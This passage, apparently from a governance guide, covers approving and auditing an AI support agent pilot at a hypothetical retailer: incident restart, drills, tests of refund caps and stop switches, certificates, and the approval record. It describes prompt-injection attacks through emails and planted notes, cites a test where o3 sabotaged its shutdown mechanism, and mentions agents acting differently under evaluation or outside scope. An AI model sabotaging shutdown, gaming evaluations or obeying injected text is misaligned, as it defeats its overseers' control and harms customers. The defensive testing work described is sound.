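CoSAI makes providers responsible for the soundness of the model, its built-in safeguards and the servers it runs on. It makes the organisations that use the model responsible for controlling prompts, checking compliance and detecting incidents. This division is sensible, since no provider could know that a kettle never reached the retailer's warehouse. But the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users still needed clarifying after NIST's May workshop, which drew more than 400 participants.

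The contract therefore has to settle them. It should give the retailer an emergency contact who answers at night, a deadline for handing over records, and the right to have the provider keep records it would normally delete. If the provider deletes records after 30 days, a note planted in the first week may be impossible to trace by the seventh week. Under the GDPR, a provider that handles customers' emails on the retailer's behalf must report breaches on its own side to the retailer "without undue delay". The regulation doesn't specify a number of hours, so the contract should set one.

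SANS adds the case of a vendor's internal test that breaks into a customer's systems, which few plans would have included before the summer of 2026. The playbook should state whom to call at the vendor, what records to request and what obligations the retailer would then have to its own customers.

### Conditions for restart, and the review

The support manager will want the agent back quickly, because her staff are answering 400 emails a day. Restart conditions that the executive approved before the pilot make that pressure easier to resist:

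- the team can explain the cause, or has removed the tool involved
- nobody can find any more of the hostile text in the places the agent reads
- the agent has new credentials, and its live settings match the approved ones
- the original attack fails on the repaired system, and so do new variants
- staff have reversed or recorded every harmful action
- someone outside the project team has checked all this, and the executive agrees

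On Thursday the engineers replay each hostile email 50 times and, as in the original test, send forbidden refund requests straight to the gateway. The replays alone wouldn't justify a restart, because an attack that fails all 50 times could still have a true success rate as high as 6%.

CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring and leadership approval at the main steps. The retailer's agent returns on day 35 to draft replies. It might send its own replies again after two days without problems, but staff should keep handling refunds for the rest of the pilot. Even if the investigators never find the cause, the agent can still draft replies because a person reads each one before it goes out.

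CoSAI suggests holding a blameless review within one or two weeks and giving each resulting task an owner and a deadline. The six agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a method related to STPA that looks for causes across the whole system. For this incident, reviewers using CAST would look beyond whether the contractor made a mistake and ask why one person could replace the live settings alone, why nothing compared them with the approved version, and why the gateway accepted proof of return from the agent itself. Each answer suggests a fix that would work no matter who the contractor was.

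### Drills

A drill shows whether people can carry out the playbook, which is hard to judge from reading it. The simplest drill is a tabletop exercise, in which the team talks through an invented incident as the organiser reveals it piece by piece. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, runs one for AI failures as a 60-minute role-play. CISA used the second of its tabletop exercises to test a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

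CoSAI advises a tabletop exercise every quarter, but this pilot lasts less than a quarter. The retailer should hold one before day 11, when the agent sends its first unsupervised reply. The scenario should have no attacker; for example, an employee might follow bad advice from the agent. Teams that rehearse only prompt injection may waste time during a real incident looking for a malicious email when there isn't one.

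Talking won't reveal that the stop switch is broken. Before day 21, when the agent gains the power to pay refunds, the retailer should also run a live drill on the test copy. The organiser turns off one control, plants five false notes and sends a hostile email, without telling the duty supervisor when. An observer then records:

- the minutes from the first harmful action to the alert, and from the alert to the stop
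- whether the revoked credentials fail when someone tries them
- how many items on the evidence list the team can produce for one conversation
- how many of the five planted notes it finds
- how long it takes to reach a person at the provider
- whether a usable draft of the breach report exists by the end of the day

Speed is the easiest of these to improve, but it can be falsely reassuring. A team that stops the agent in two minutes but finds only three of the five notes will have the same incident again after the restart. The retailer should keep the observer's raw timings, which an auditor will want to see, and repeat any part that failed.

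The drill is also worth running on a day when the IT manager is away. SANS goes further and asks whether a company has rehearsed two serious incidents in the same week. A small retailer may reasonably skip that, but it should at least know who would answer 400 emails a day while the people who understand the agent are investigating it.

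## Checking that the requirements are met

After a contractor restored the agent's old settings one evening, all of the retailer's documents still described a safe system. An executive who reviewed them the next morning would have found nothing wrong.

Someone therefore has to check the running system. This reviewer should not work on the project, but needn't be a security specialist. A person from finance or internal audit can do most of the checks with an engineer's help.

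### Written, installed and shown to work

Auditors distinguish between a control that is suitably designed and one that operates effectively. *Response to Consultation* applies this distinction to AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, sent the response in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In one example, an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The deployer's evidence would include the agent's tool settings, transaction limits and tool call records, along with an independent test that tries to make the agent act outside its authority.

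The support desk's written policy of 20 refunds a day shows only that someone chose a limit. A reviewer can confirm that the cap is installed by checking the gateway's settings. But the count might restart with every session, and the reviewer will discover that only by requesting a 21st refund that day from a new session.

Some audit steps in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* check only that policies exist, that leaders have signed them and that staff have had training. A missing signature is a warning sign, but the retailer could pass all these steps with a cap that doesn't work.

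| Requirement | Written | Installed | Shown to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A table of paths, controls and owners | The agent's live permissions match the table | A request outside those permissions fails |
| Refund cap | A policy of 20 a day | The live gateway has a limit of 20 | The 21st request fails, even from a new session |
| Injection test | The testers' report | The raw logs and hostile emails are on file | A sample of the attacks gives similar results when the reviewer reruns it |
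| Incident playbook | Steps, names and telephone numbers | The alert and the stop switch are connected | The supervisor on duty stops the agent in an unannounced drill |

### The threat model against live permissions

The reviewer should start with the live system, because the threat model may omit a tool that someone added later. She asks an engineer to export the agent's current permissions while she watches, then looks for each one in the threat model. The six agencies also recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and periodically comparing it with the agents actually running. For a single pilot, the engineer can list every account and key that can reach the order database or the gateway. The pilot fails this check if the list includes a forgotten key from an early prototype, even if nobody has used it.

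A correct list of permissions may still have no effect if the software checks it only when the agent starts. To test this, the engineer withdraws the agent's access to the order lookup while the agent is working in the test copy. The next lookup should fail. If lookups continue until a restart, withdrawing access during a real incident wouldn't stop them either.

The limit on customer data also needs a direct test. The engineer should send the lookup a request for a stranger's order, using a credential issued for the reviewer's own email address, and the lookup should return nothing. If the reviewer only emails the agent to ask for a stranger's address and it declines, she still doesn't know whether the lookup enforces the limit, because she has tested only the model's response.

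### Trying to exceed the cap

In the test copy, the reviewer has the engineer send the gateway requests that it should refuse:

- a refund of $200.01
- a refund on an order with no logged return
- a 21st refund, from a new session
- two refunds at the same moment, when the gateway has already paid 19
- the same refund again, as if the confirmation had gone missing

In the fourth case, the gateway should pay one refund and refuse the other. The reviewer then compares digital fingerprints of the rules in the copy and in the live gateway. If the fingerprints differ, the results may not apply to the live system.

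Once the live agent can pay refunds, the reviewer can also act as a mystery shopper. She buys a kettle, keeps it, and emails the support desk from her ordinary address to claim that she sent it back. If she receives the refund, the control has failed. If she doesn't, she can check the gateway's log to see whether the agent requested it.

Staff approval is also a control, and the reviewer can test it by planting a false $650 claim in the approval queue. The agent's summary of the claim includes a return that is missing from the warehouse record beside it. If an employee approves the claim, the test has shown that this check can fail. One refusal is much weaker evidence that the check works, so the reviewer should repeat the test with different staff.

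### Rerunning the testers' attacks

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for advanced AI developers, distinguishes independent robustness tests from confirmatory assessments, which examine whether existing results are well supported. A confirmatory assessment may include replication, and the retailer can do a small assessment in a day. The testers should send the raw logs directly to the reviewer, who chooses the sample herself.

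Rereading the logs checks the scoring. Of the 700 attempts in the support-desk test, the testers recorded 698 as failing to produce a harmful action. Suppose the reviewer picks 30 of those at random and looks them up in the payment records and mail log. If the testers had misjudged 10% of the failures, she would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one error:

1 − (1 − 0.10)^30 = 0.96

If they had misjudged only 1%, her chance would fall to 26%. The sample can therefore expose frequent errors from careless scoring, but it will probably miss rare ones. If a program can detect the harm, such as an invented address in an outgoing email, she should have it check every record.

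The reviewer can rerun some of the attacks to check that the report still describes this agent. For example, the reviewer might take five of the 24 emails that led the agent to request a false refund and send each one to the copy ten times. At least some of the 50 attempts should produce a false request. If none does, someone may have changed the model, the instructions or a filter since the test. The old report is then no longer good evidence about the agent, even if the agent has become safer.

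### Timing the stop and tracing a decision

Mallah warns that an organisation can keep the authority to shut down an agent while losing the ability to do so. The reviewer should therefore choose the time of the shutdown drill and test whichever supervisor is on duty. She should measure the time until the agent completes its last action, which may be well after someone presses the switch.

She should check the gateway's log rather than rely on the agent's own confirmation that it has stopped. Mallah cites tests by Palisade Research, a non-profit, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. That model is now old and the tests were artificial, but the log is better evidence in any case. A drill in the copy can't show that the switch is connected to the live system, so the reviewer should also order one real stop during a quiet hour, when staff would have to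 answer only a few emails by hand.

The agencies recommend having a way to return an agent to an earlier version known to be safe. The reviewer can ask engineers to restore the copy from its latest backup and compare the result with the approved settings. This check would have exposed the problem with the retailer's old backup before the contractor used it.

Finally, she picks one refund from the previous week and asks staff to show why the agent paid it. AIUC recommends answering from records like those on the playbook's evidence list and treating the model's written reasoning as an unverified explanation. Such an explanation can be plausible without matching the steps the model took.

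### What standards and certificates establish

The vendor may offer certificates in place of some of these checks. The main standards differ in whether anyone has to attack an agent:

| Standard | What it covers | Adversarial testing | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Does not measure whether an agent's safeguards work | Accredited bodies issue certificates |
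| SOC 2 | A service company's general controls | Does not cover agent-specific risks | Auditors issue reports |
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent and its safeguards | At least quarterly, by an outside party | AIUC issues certificates; latest release cited here is from July 2026 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK code behind it | Basic security throughout an AI system's life | Principle of "appropriate testing and evaluation" | The first is a European standard, the second a voluntary code |
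| NIST's agent overlays | Security controls for single and multiple agents | Not yet settled | Proposed topics only |

ISO/IEC 42001 certification can show that a vendor assigns responsibility for AI and reviews its work. The accounting firm Sensiba says the standard does not measure whether an agent's safeguards work. Sensiba has a commercial interest in saying this because it sells audits for AIUC-1, but Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* also describes ISO/IEC 42001 as covering the management system rather than the agent's behaviour.

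A SOC 2 Type I report covers the design of a company's controls at one point in time, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period. A Type II report is useful evidence about things like who can log in to the vendor's servers, but an agent on those servers could still follow an instruction in a customer's PDF.

AIUC-1 comes closest to what the retailer needs. Its July 2026 text calls for caps on transactions and quarterly outside tests of the agent's tool calls and resistance to prompt injection. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a certificate lasts 12 months, but only if the quarterly testing continues. The voice AI company ElevenLabs reports that its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests for their certificate, but a buyer can't tell from that number whether the attacks adapted to the agents' defences.

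Zeltser identifies a conflict of interest in the scheme. AIUC writes the framework, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified unsafe agents. This incentive is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much insurance AIUC sells and what the policies cover.

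The vendor also chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify. The retailer should ask which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and request the latest quarterly results. Even AIUC, which profits from certification, told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a customer has configured and controlled its own system properly.

ETSI, a European standards body, adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. Countries had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard (ETSI, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*, 2025). It has 13 principles, and ETSI (2026) lists indirect prompt injection among the risks it addresses. The standard builds on the UK government's code of practice for AI cyber security and earlier guidelines from the National Cyber Security Centre (ETSI, *A world first*, 2026). ETSI expects it to support the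 EU's AI Act, but Estonia's standards catalogue lists no directive or regulation linked to it.

A vendor that claims to follow EN 304 223 should say who assessed its compliance and what testing it considered appropriate. ETSI describes how to make that assessment in a separate document, TS 104 216. Small differences in a standard's wording can determine whether a test is required or only recommended. Under Statement 28 of the Australian government's AI standard, for example, agencies "must" test for harmful inputs but only "should" carry out red-teaming.

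NIST's overlays are sets of controls selected from its security catalogue, SP 800-53, and adapted to particular kinds of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026, still lists the single-agent and multi-agent overlays as proposed use cases. The only outline on the page, which NIST (2026) issued for discussion in January, covers predictive AI. A vendor that claims to comply with NIST's agent overlay is therefore claiming to meet requirements that NIST has not yet published.

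### Changes that make evidence out of date

Test results apply to the system as it was on the day of the test. AIUC recommends listing in advance the changes that require a new assessment, and then repeating only the work that each change affects. At the support desk, the list might look like this:

| Change | Example | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider releases a successor | Fixed and adaptive attacks, and honest emails to check usefulness |
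| Tool | The agent gains the power to change delivery addresses | Threat model, permissions, and attacks that use the new tool alone or with others |
| Data source | The agent starts reading product reviews | Threat model, and attacks hidden in reviews |
| Instructions | A manager adds "be generous to loyal customers" | Fixed attacks, honest emails, and adaptive attacks on refunds |
| User group | The agent starts serving trade customers with large orders | Threat model, refund limits and privacy checks |

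Direct tests of the gateway remain valid after a model change if the gateway and the systems it relies on stay the same, so the retailer can focus retesting on the model's behaviour.

Changes to instructions are easy to miss because anyone who can edit a paragraph can make one. AIUC-1 suggests formal approval for material changes to an agent's instructions, for adding or removing safeguards, and for other changes that shift evaluation results by, for example, 10%. The retailer can enforce its own rule by having software compare the live settings with the approved version every few minutes. If they differ, the gateway stops refunds and replies until someone investigates. This check would have caught the old backup on Monday evening, before the first false refund.

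Evidence also goes out of date when the system stays the same, because attackers learn new methods. AIUC-1's three months is a reasonable maximum age for a test of this agent. A test just before day 21, when refunds begin, would therefore cover the rest of the 40-day pilot, unless one of the listed changes occurs or researchers publish a new attack on the same product.

### When the provider changes the model

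Changes may come from the vendor rather than the deployer. Veeva, which supplies software to life-science companies, announces AI releases on the same day it applies them to customers' general-release systems (Veeva, 2026). These releases may include new agents or model updates. A customer who first learns of an update that day has no time to test it before staff start using it.

If the provider lets customers fix the model version, the retailer should do so for the whole pilot. Otherwise, its contract should require notice of any version change, perhaps ten working days, and access to the new version for testing. The gateway can also keep a list of approved models and restrict the agent to drafts when the provider's response names a model that isn't on it. The list has to include any models that a safety classifier may divert requests to, and the retailer needs test results for those too.

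A provider might change a model without changing its name, so the retailer should also rerun its fixed attacks every week. Suppose the set contains 200 attacks, and the approved agent requested a harmful action in eight of them. That count will vary by chance. Assume each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. If the retailer investigates whenever the count reaches 15, an unchanged agent will cause a false alarm in fewer than 2% of runs. The retailer will investigate about 64% of the time if a change doubles the agent's failure rate from 4% to 8%, and about 98% of the time if a change triples it.

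This weekly run is an inexpensive way to catch larger changes, but it would miss many smaller ones. It also wouldn't detect a model that had become more vulnerable only to attacks outside the set. A normal result therefore shouldn't replace the full retest when the provider announces a new version.

### How much partial checks are worth

The six agencies warn that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably. They explain that small changes in wording can alter the results and that tests only partly reproduce real conditions. Mallah adds that a test is valid only if it controls for the possibility that an agent behaves differently when it detects an evaluation.

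These warnings are convincing when applied to any claim that an agent will behave safely in general. A reviewer can't establish that by rerunning 50 emails, or even 5,000. The extended covert observation under realistic conditions that Mallah calls for would help, but a 40-day pilot leaves little time for it. The mystery shopper's email applies the same idea on a very small scale.

The warnings apply much less to the check on the refund cap. The gateway counts refunds the same way whether or not the model detects a test, and engineers have long known how to test such a rule. They could still overlook a second route to the payment system, so a successful check of the gateway doesn't prove the whole design is sound.

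Partial checks are also better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If the 21st refund goes through, the reviewer knows that the cap is broken, even if the science of evaluating agents is poor. The agencies that call reliable validation nearly impossible still recommend regular red-teaming and security assessments, and advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

The main danger is that readers will mistake a page of passed checks for proof of safety. The reviewer should therefore give no overall score and report each result separately, with its date, the system version tested and what the check could not have detected.

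## The approval decision

The reviewer's results now go to the executive, who decides whether the pilot can start. The checks don't show whether the company can bear the remaining risk or whether the pilot is worth it, so the executive has to make those judgements and sign them.

### Who decides what

At the hypothetical retailer, the support manager is the business owner. She proposes the pilot, states what it should achieve and finds the money for its controls. The security lead writes an opinion on the evidence but doesn't approve the pilot. The chief operating officer approves it and accepts the residual risk. The board sets limits on the risk any pilot may carry and sees the exceptions.

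The support manager shouldn't accept the risk alone, because she would gain from the pilot while others would bear most of its losses. Suppose it would save her department $20,000 but has a 10% chance of causing an incident that costs $300,000. The expected loss is $30,000, so the company should expect to lose $10,000 overall. The pilot may still look good to her because the saving appears in her budget, while the loss falls on finance, the legal department and any customer whose address leaks.

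Deadlines add to the pressure. In September, the accounting firm EY (2026) published a survey on AI governance covering 202 senior decision-makers at large US public companies. Of those piloting or deploying agents, 47% admitted bypassing governance at some point to meet a deployment deadline (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*).

The security lead has the opposite incentive. He would probably be blamed for a breach and get little credit for faster replies, so he might turn down pilots that the company ought to run. The chief operating officer is accountable for both the savings and the losses, and may overrule him, but should write down why, and the board should be told. The support manager should also sign the record, so that she can't later claim she didn't know about the refund cap.

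The six agencies advise organisations to define in their policies who owns the risks from agents, but don't specify which post that should be. Many companies haven't settled this. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* that 37% of the 3,600 business decision-makers surveyed by the research firm Vanson Bourne said AI had confused who owns a decision.

Independent advice is only useful if the adviser understands the system. APRA (2026), which supervises Australia's banks, insurers and pension funds, told them in an April letter that it expects their risk and audit staff to be able to assess AI systems independently. When it examined a selection of the largest institutions in late 2025, it found that many of these teams lacked the skills and tools to do so. A retailer's security lead may also lack them and need to pay for help.

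APRA also found that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries. A board can avoid this by setting limits that its own staff can check. The retailer's board might require that it approve any pilot that could lose more than $60,000, or that can open the records of customers who haven't contacted the company. It doesn't need to approve each pilot within those limits. It should receive a short list of the pilots that exceeded them, the cases in which an executive overruled the security lead, and any agent still running after its approval expired.

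In a small company, one person may be the business owner, the executive and most of the board. That person could ask an outside accountant or a non-executive director to read the evidence and countersign.

### How much evidence to ask for

If every agent needed three weeks of outside testing, departments with simple ideas would have a reason not to seek approval. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Bradesco uses a classification tree to sort its AI projects by whether they use personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination leads to a risk level and a set of controls.

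The retailer could manage with two questions: what can the agent reach, and can the company undo what it does?

| | Light route | Full route |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Reads only public data and writes text for staff | Moves money, reads private records or takes actions that are hard to undo |
| Threat model | One page | A table of paths, with an owner and a test for each |
| Limits | No credentials for company systems, and a network that blocks access to them | Least privilege, a gateway and a maximum loss |
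| Injection test | Staff run a fixed set of attacks | A third-party tester runs adaptive attacks on the configured pilot |
| Playbook | A named person who can switch the agent off | A written playbook, a tabletop exercise and a live drill |
| Approval | Head of department, within two working days | Executive, after an independent check of the running system |

An agent that reads competitors' websites and writes a weekly summary of their prices would qualify for the light route because it has no customer data to leak and no way to spend money. A competitor could still hide an instruction on its site that makes the agent report false prices, which might lead a buyer to make a poor decision.

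The light route is safe only while that remains true. The six agencies recommend mechanisms to stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving to riskier ones on its own. The retailer should also watch for staff who gradually expand an agent's role. Giving the price agent access to the company's own sales figures should send the project to the full route, even though it may seem like a small improvement.

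Some agents fall between the two. An agent that edits product descriptions on the retailer's website reads nothing private, and staff can restore the old text in minutes. But if it could also change prices, an injected instruction might make it list a $300 oven for $3, and the retailer could face a dispute with everyone who ordered one. The retailer could remove the agent's ability to change prices and use the light route with one extra control, a quick way to restore the text. If the agent must set prices, it needs the full route.

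The full route doesn't have to be complete on the first day. The support agent can draft replies before the outside testers have finished. But it already reads private records at that stage, and EchoLeak showed that data can leave a company without anyone sending a message. The restricted lookup and the blocked connections therefore have to be in place from the start.

### Four outcomes

| Outcome | When it fits | Example at the support desk |
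|---|---|---|
| Send back | Evidence is missing, out of date or about a different system | The test report covers the provider's model but not the retailer's gateway |
| Refuse | The evidence shows a risk above the company's limit that no affordable control would reduce, or a benefit too small to justify it | The order system can't restrict a lookup to one customer, and replacing it would cost more than the agent could save |
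| Approve with conditions | A known gap remains, and a limit on the agent contains it until someone closes it | The retest is two weeks away, so the agent may only draft replies |
| Approve | The evidence meets every requirement, and the remaining risk is within the board's limit | The testers have finished and their attacks on the repaired system fail |

The executive should first decide whether there is enough good evidence to judge the pilot's risk. If there isn't, the executive should return the proposal with a list of what is missing and a date for resubmitting it. Refusing at that stage would mean rejecting a pilot that might be safe, while approving it would mean accepting a risk of unknown size.

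Good results in one area shouldn't offset a failure in another. A supervisor's ability to stop the agent in two minutes doesn't make up for a lookup that exposes 90,000 customers' records, because a single reply could disclose thousands of them before anyone stopped it.

A condition of approval should restrict the agent until the team has done the required work. A condition such as "The team will fix the notes by February" lets the agent run with a known flaw, and it will keep running past February if the engineers are busy. If the agent has no notes tool until the repaired version passes its retest, a delay is somewhat inconvenient for the project but doesn't harm customers.

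Executives should also check the expected benefit. In a poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, only 22% of respondents said the return on AI had met or exceeded expectations, and 23% thought it was too early to tell (*Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026). An executive can refuse even a well-protected pilot if a better returns page on the website would prevent most of the emails.

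Reviews that never change a decision are probably a formality. In EY's survey, 92% of the organisations that put AI deployments through formal assurance reviews found problems, and the reviews changed some deployment decisions. EY sells assurance, so it benefits from this finding. Neely suggests that any company with an approval process ask when a review last changed the outcome.

### An approval record for the support desk

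Suppose the retailer wants to start on Monday 11 January 2027. The outside testers got false "return received" entries into the agent's notes, as described earlier. Engineers have changed the notes, but the testers haven't yet attacked the new version. The record might read as follows, with names in place of job titles:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approved with conditions on 8 January 2027 by the chief operating officer. The support manager and the security lead have also signed. |
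| Purpose | Cut the average wait for a reply from nine hours to two without more wrong answers |
| Scope | One inbox, one named model version and the tools in version 3 of the threat model. The notes tool stays off. |
| Risk accepted | Up to $50,000 in wrongful refunds over the pilot, plus fraud that staff approve. A small chance that a customer's details reach a stranger, which nobody could undo. |
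| Departure from official advice | The six-agency guidance advises agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This one reads personal data and pays refunds. Reasons: one customer's records per email, capped refunds and a tested stop switch. |
| Before day 1 | The reviewer confirms that the lookup refuses a stranger's order and that the gateway blocks the agent if its settings change. |
| Before day 11 (unsupervised replies) | The testers finish their retest, including the notes, and staff complete a tabletop exercise. |
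| Before day 21 (refunds up to $50) | The gateway refuses every forbidden request in the reviewer's test, and staff pass a live drill. |
| Before day 31 (refunds up to $200) | Finance has matched every refund so far with a warehouse return. |
| End the pilot early if | A second serious incident occurs, the provider withdraws the approved model without time to test its successor, or staff have to correct more than one draft in ten after the first week. |
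| Expiry | Friday 5 March 2027, at the close of business. The agent's credentials stop working then. |
| Consider expansion only if | The wait has fallen to two hours, a check of 200 random replies finds no more errors than in staff replies, and the team can explain every serious incident. A new tool or inbox needs a new record. |

The conditions for ending the pilot are separate from the playbook's triggers for stopping the agent. After one serious incident, the agent stays off until the team has repaired the system. A second serious incident ends the pilot because it suggests that the team doesn't understand the system well enough to continue.

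Setting the expiry date in software prevents a common lapse, in which teams abandon a pilot without removing its access. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey of 202 technology and security leaders that Enterprise Management Associates conducted for Cequence Security, a security vendor. The survey found that 30% of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely or discontinued. Many of these had credentials and access to live systems but were never cleaned up. An abandoned agent with a working key is useful to an attacker because nobody is monitoring it.

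The retailer should agree on the criteria for expansion before the pilot starts, before anyone has eight weeks of work to defend. The criteria in the record measure usefulness and ordinary mistakes, so even an agent that meets them needs a new prompt injection test if it is given more power.

### Whether to keep agents to low-risk work

Taken literally, the word "only" in the six agencies' advice rules out this pilot, but other parts of their guidance are less strict. They also recommend phased access, temporary credentials and human approval, which an agent confined to low-risk tasks would rarely need. Their conclusion advises starting with low-risk tasks and prioritizing reversibility and containment over efficiency until standards and evaluation methods mature.

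The low-risk rule therefore looks more like a starting point for an immature technology than a permanent ban. But executives shouldn't use this reading to dismiss the word "only", since the agencies could easily have written "at first" instead.

The guidance supports its advice with hypothetical scenarios and gives no figures for losses. The adaptive attacks described earlier are better evidence for caution, because they beat nearly every model in at least some scenarios. The survey for Cequence also offers some evidence of trouble in ordinary use, with 65% of enterprises having seen an agent act outside its intended scope and 29% reporting a measurable impact on the organisation. Cequence gains if companies worry about this. The 29% is the more useful figure, because the 65% could include many trivial cases.

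Opponents of waiting say slow approval has its own risks. AWS interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations for its *Reimagine 2026* report. Markovic writes that some of these organisations still used review processes designed for six-month IT programmes. When a two-week experiment waits a month for approval, some teams stop asking. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% of respondents said AI projects need faster authorisation to stay competitive, and 31% reported unapproved tools in use. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the security implications, and said "blocking access doesn't work."

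Even APRA, a cautious supervisor, accepts part of this argument. It warns in its letter that failing to embrace AI may put a business at a strategic disadvantage. APRA describes banks and insurers trying AI in claims triage and loan applications, which are sensitive tasks, and asks for better controls but does not tell them to stop.

The evidence that delay causes unapproved use is thin, though. AWS sells AI services and gains from quick approval. Neither its interviews nor the Vanson Bourne figures compare unapproved use at companies with fast and slow approval, so staff might use unapproved tools just as often where approval is quick. Speed may cause problems too. Among companies that had deployed or scaled AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy or compliance problems, and 25% had lost visibility or control, including over agents' permissions. But Pogorelec gives no matching figures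 for slower companies, so these don't prove that speed was the cause. Of the people who want faster approval, 91% also said their company's controls need to be more effective, so most don't seem to want weaker approval.

Staff can bypass a slow approval process much more easily for some tasks than for others. A support employee can paste a customer's complaint into a personal chatbot account, but she can't connect that chatbot to the payment system because she doesn't have the credentials. Quick approval of an agent that drafts replies might therefore draw staff away from riskier tools, but quick approval of automatic refunds wouldn't replace anything they could set up themselves. The retailer should decide quickly on the drafting agent and take more time over automatic refunds.

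It can also make unapproved tools harder to use. APRA found that many institutions relied on written policies or on detecting misuse afterwards, without technical restrictions to prevent it. The Canadian manager's experience suggests that restrictions work better when staff also have an approved tool that does the job.

The cost of waiting is easy to estimate. Suppose the agent would save four minutes on each of 400 emails a day, or about 27 hours of work. At $25 an hour, a ten-day delay costs about $6,700. If a serious incident would cost $300,000, the delay pays for itself when it lowers the chance of one by a little over two percentage points:

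$6,700 ÷ $300,000 ≈ 2.2%

A test that finds an unrestricted lookup could easily do that, but waiting another ten days for a committee to meet probably wouldn't. Critics are right to attack this kind of delay.

The agencies' rule is a sensible default for an agent that handles money or private records, and the case for an exception depends on how well the company can limit the harm. That case is fairly good for refunds, because the $4,000 daily cap holds even if the model fails, but weaker for customers' addresses. A cautious executive could have the lookup leave out addresses, since the agent can say when a kettle will arrive without them. Staff would handle the few emails that need an address, and the pilot would no longer risk its most serious irreversible harm.

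### How many organisations test agents or rehearse incidents

Asking for all of this means asking for more than most organisations have. Surveys give only a rough picture, and most of their sponsors sell something that would close the gaps they report. NeuralTrust, which published *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), sells agent security, Grant Thornton and Deloitte sell advice, and ISACA sells training and credentials. DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) provides official UK statistics but covers AI in general rather than agents specifically.

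| Survey | Respondents | What the organisation has or does | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | 160 security leaders, August–September 2025 | Adversarial testing | 19% |
| Grant Thornton | About 950 US business leaders, early 2026 | A tested AI incident playbook | About 20% |
| ISACA | More than 3,400 audit, security and privacy professionals, 2026 | A documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI | 12% |
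| Mascellino, on the Cequence survey | 202 technology and security leaders, 2026 | Automated means to detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes | 32% |
| Deloitte | 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries | A mature governance model for agents | 21% |
| DSIT and Home Office | UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI, August–December 2025 | Cyber security practices for AI risks | 24% |

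Despite its title, NeuralTrust's report describes practice in 2025. None of these figures measures the share of organisations that had an outside party attack an agent before approving it.

The two surveys on rehearsed procedures differ partly because of their wording. ISACA asked about regular testing, and 39% of its respondents didn't know whether their organisation had a shutdown process, so some may have overlooked one. Grant Thornton asked business leaders, who may be more optimistic than the staff who would carry out the plan. Another 48% of its respondents had a playbook that nobody had tested, according to The Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit*. Larger companies were also more likely to have a tested playbook. The share was 12% among companies with revenue of $100 million to $1 billion, and 38% among those above $5 billion.

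Self-reported figures may also make respondents look better than they are. In the Cequence survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the least privilege necessary. A vendor may therefore be telling the truth when it says that no other customer has asked for a live drill, but this is weak evidence that the retailer doesn't need one.

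### Where the law requires a decision

In its letter, APRA expects the Australian banks, insurers and pension fund trustees it regulates to carry out comprehensive risk and security assessments before they deploy AI and throughout its use, assign ownership at every stage, and keep people involved in high-risk decisions. Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) call these the regulator's first published AI-specific expectations of boards and accountable executives in *APRA's AI letter*. APRA isn't proposing additional requirements "at this stage", but its existing standards cover AI risk and it says it will pursue enforcement where appropriate. The letter doesn't require a particular executive to sign for each pilot, though an institution would find it hard to show ownership without a similar record.

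The GDPR gives the retailer duties before the pilot as well as after a breach. Under Article 35, a company must assess the impact on people's rights before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put those rights at high risk, particularly when it uses new technology. It must also seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one. The support-desk team can reuse much of its threat model for this assessment, including the data-flow diagram.

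The GDPR also limits which risks the chief operating officer can accept on the company's behalf. An executive may risk the company's $50,000, but a customer who is hiding from a former partner hasn't agreed to share the risk. If the assessment shows a high risk to customers that the retailer can't reduce, Article 36 requires the retailer to consult the data protection authority before processing begins.

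The EU's AI Act places further duties on organisations that use systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. A refund agent is unlikely to be in that class, but a recruitment agent built with the same tools could be. The team proposing a pilot should therefore state on the approval form what decisions the agent will make about people, and a lawyer should check this before the pilot starts.
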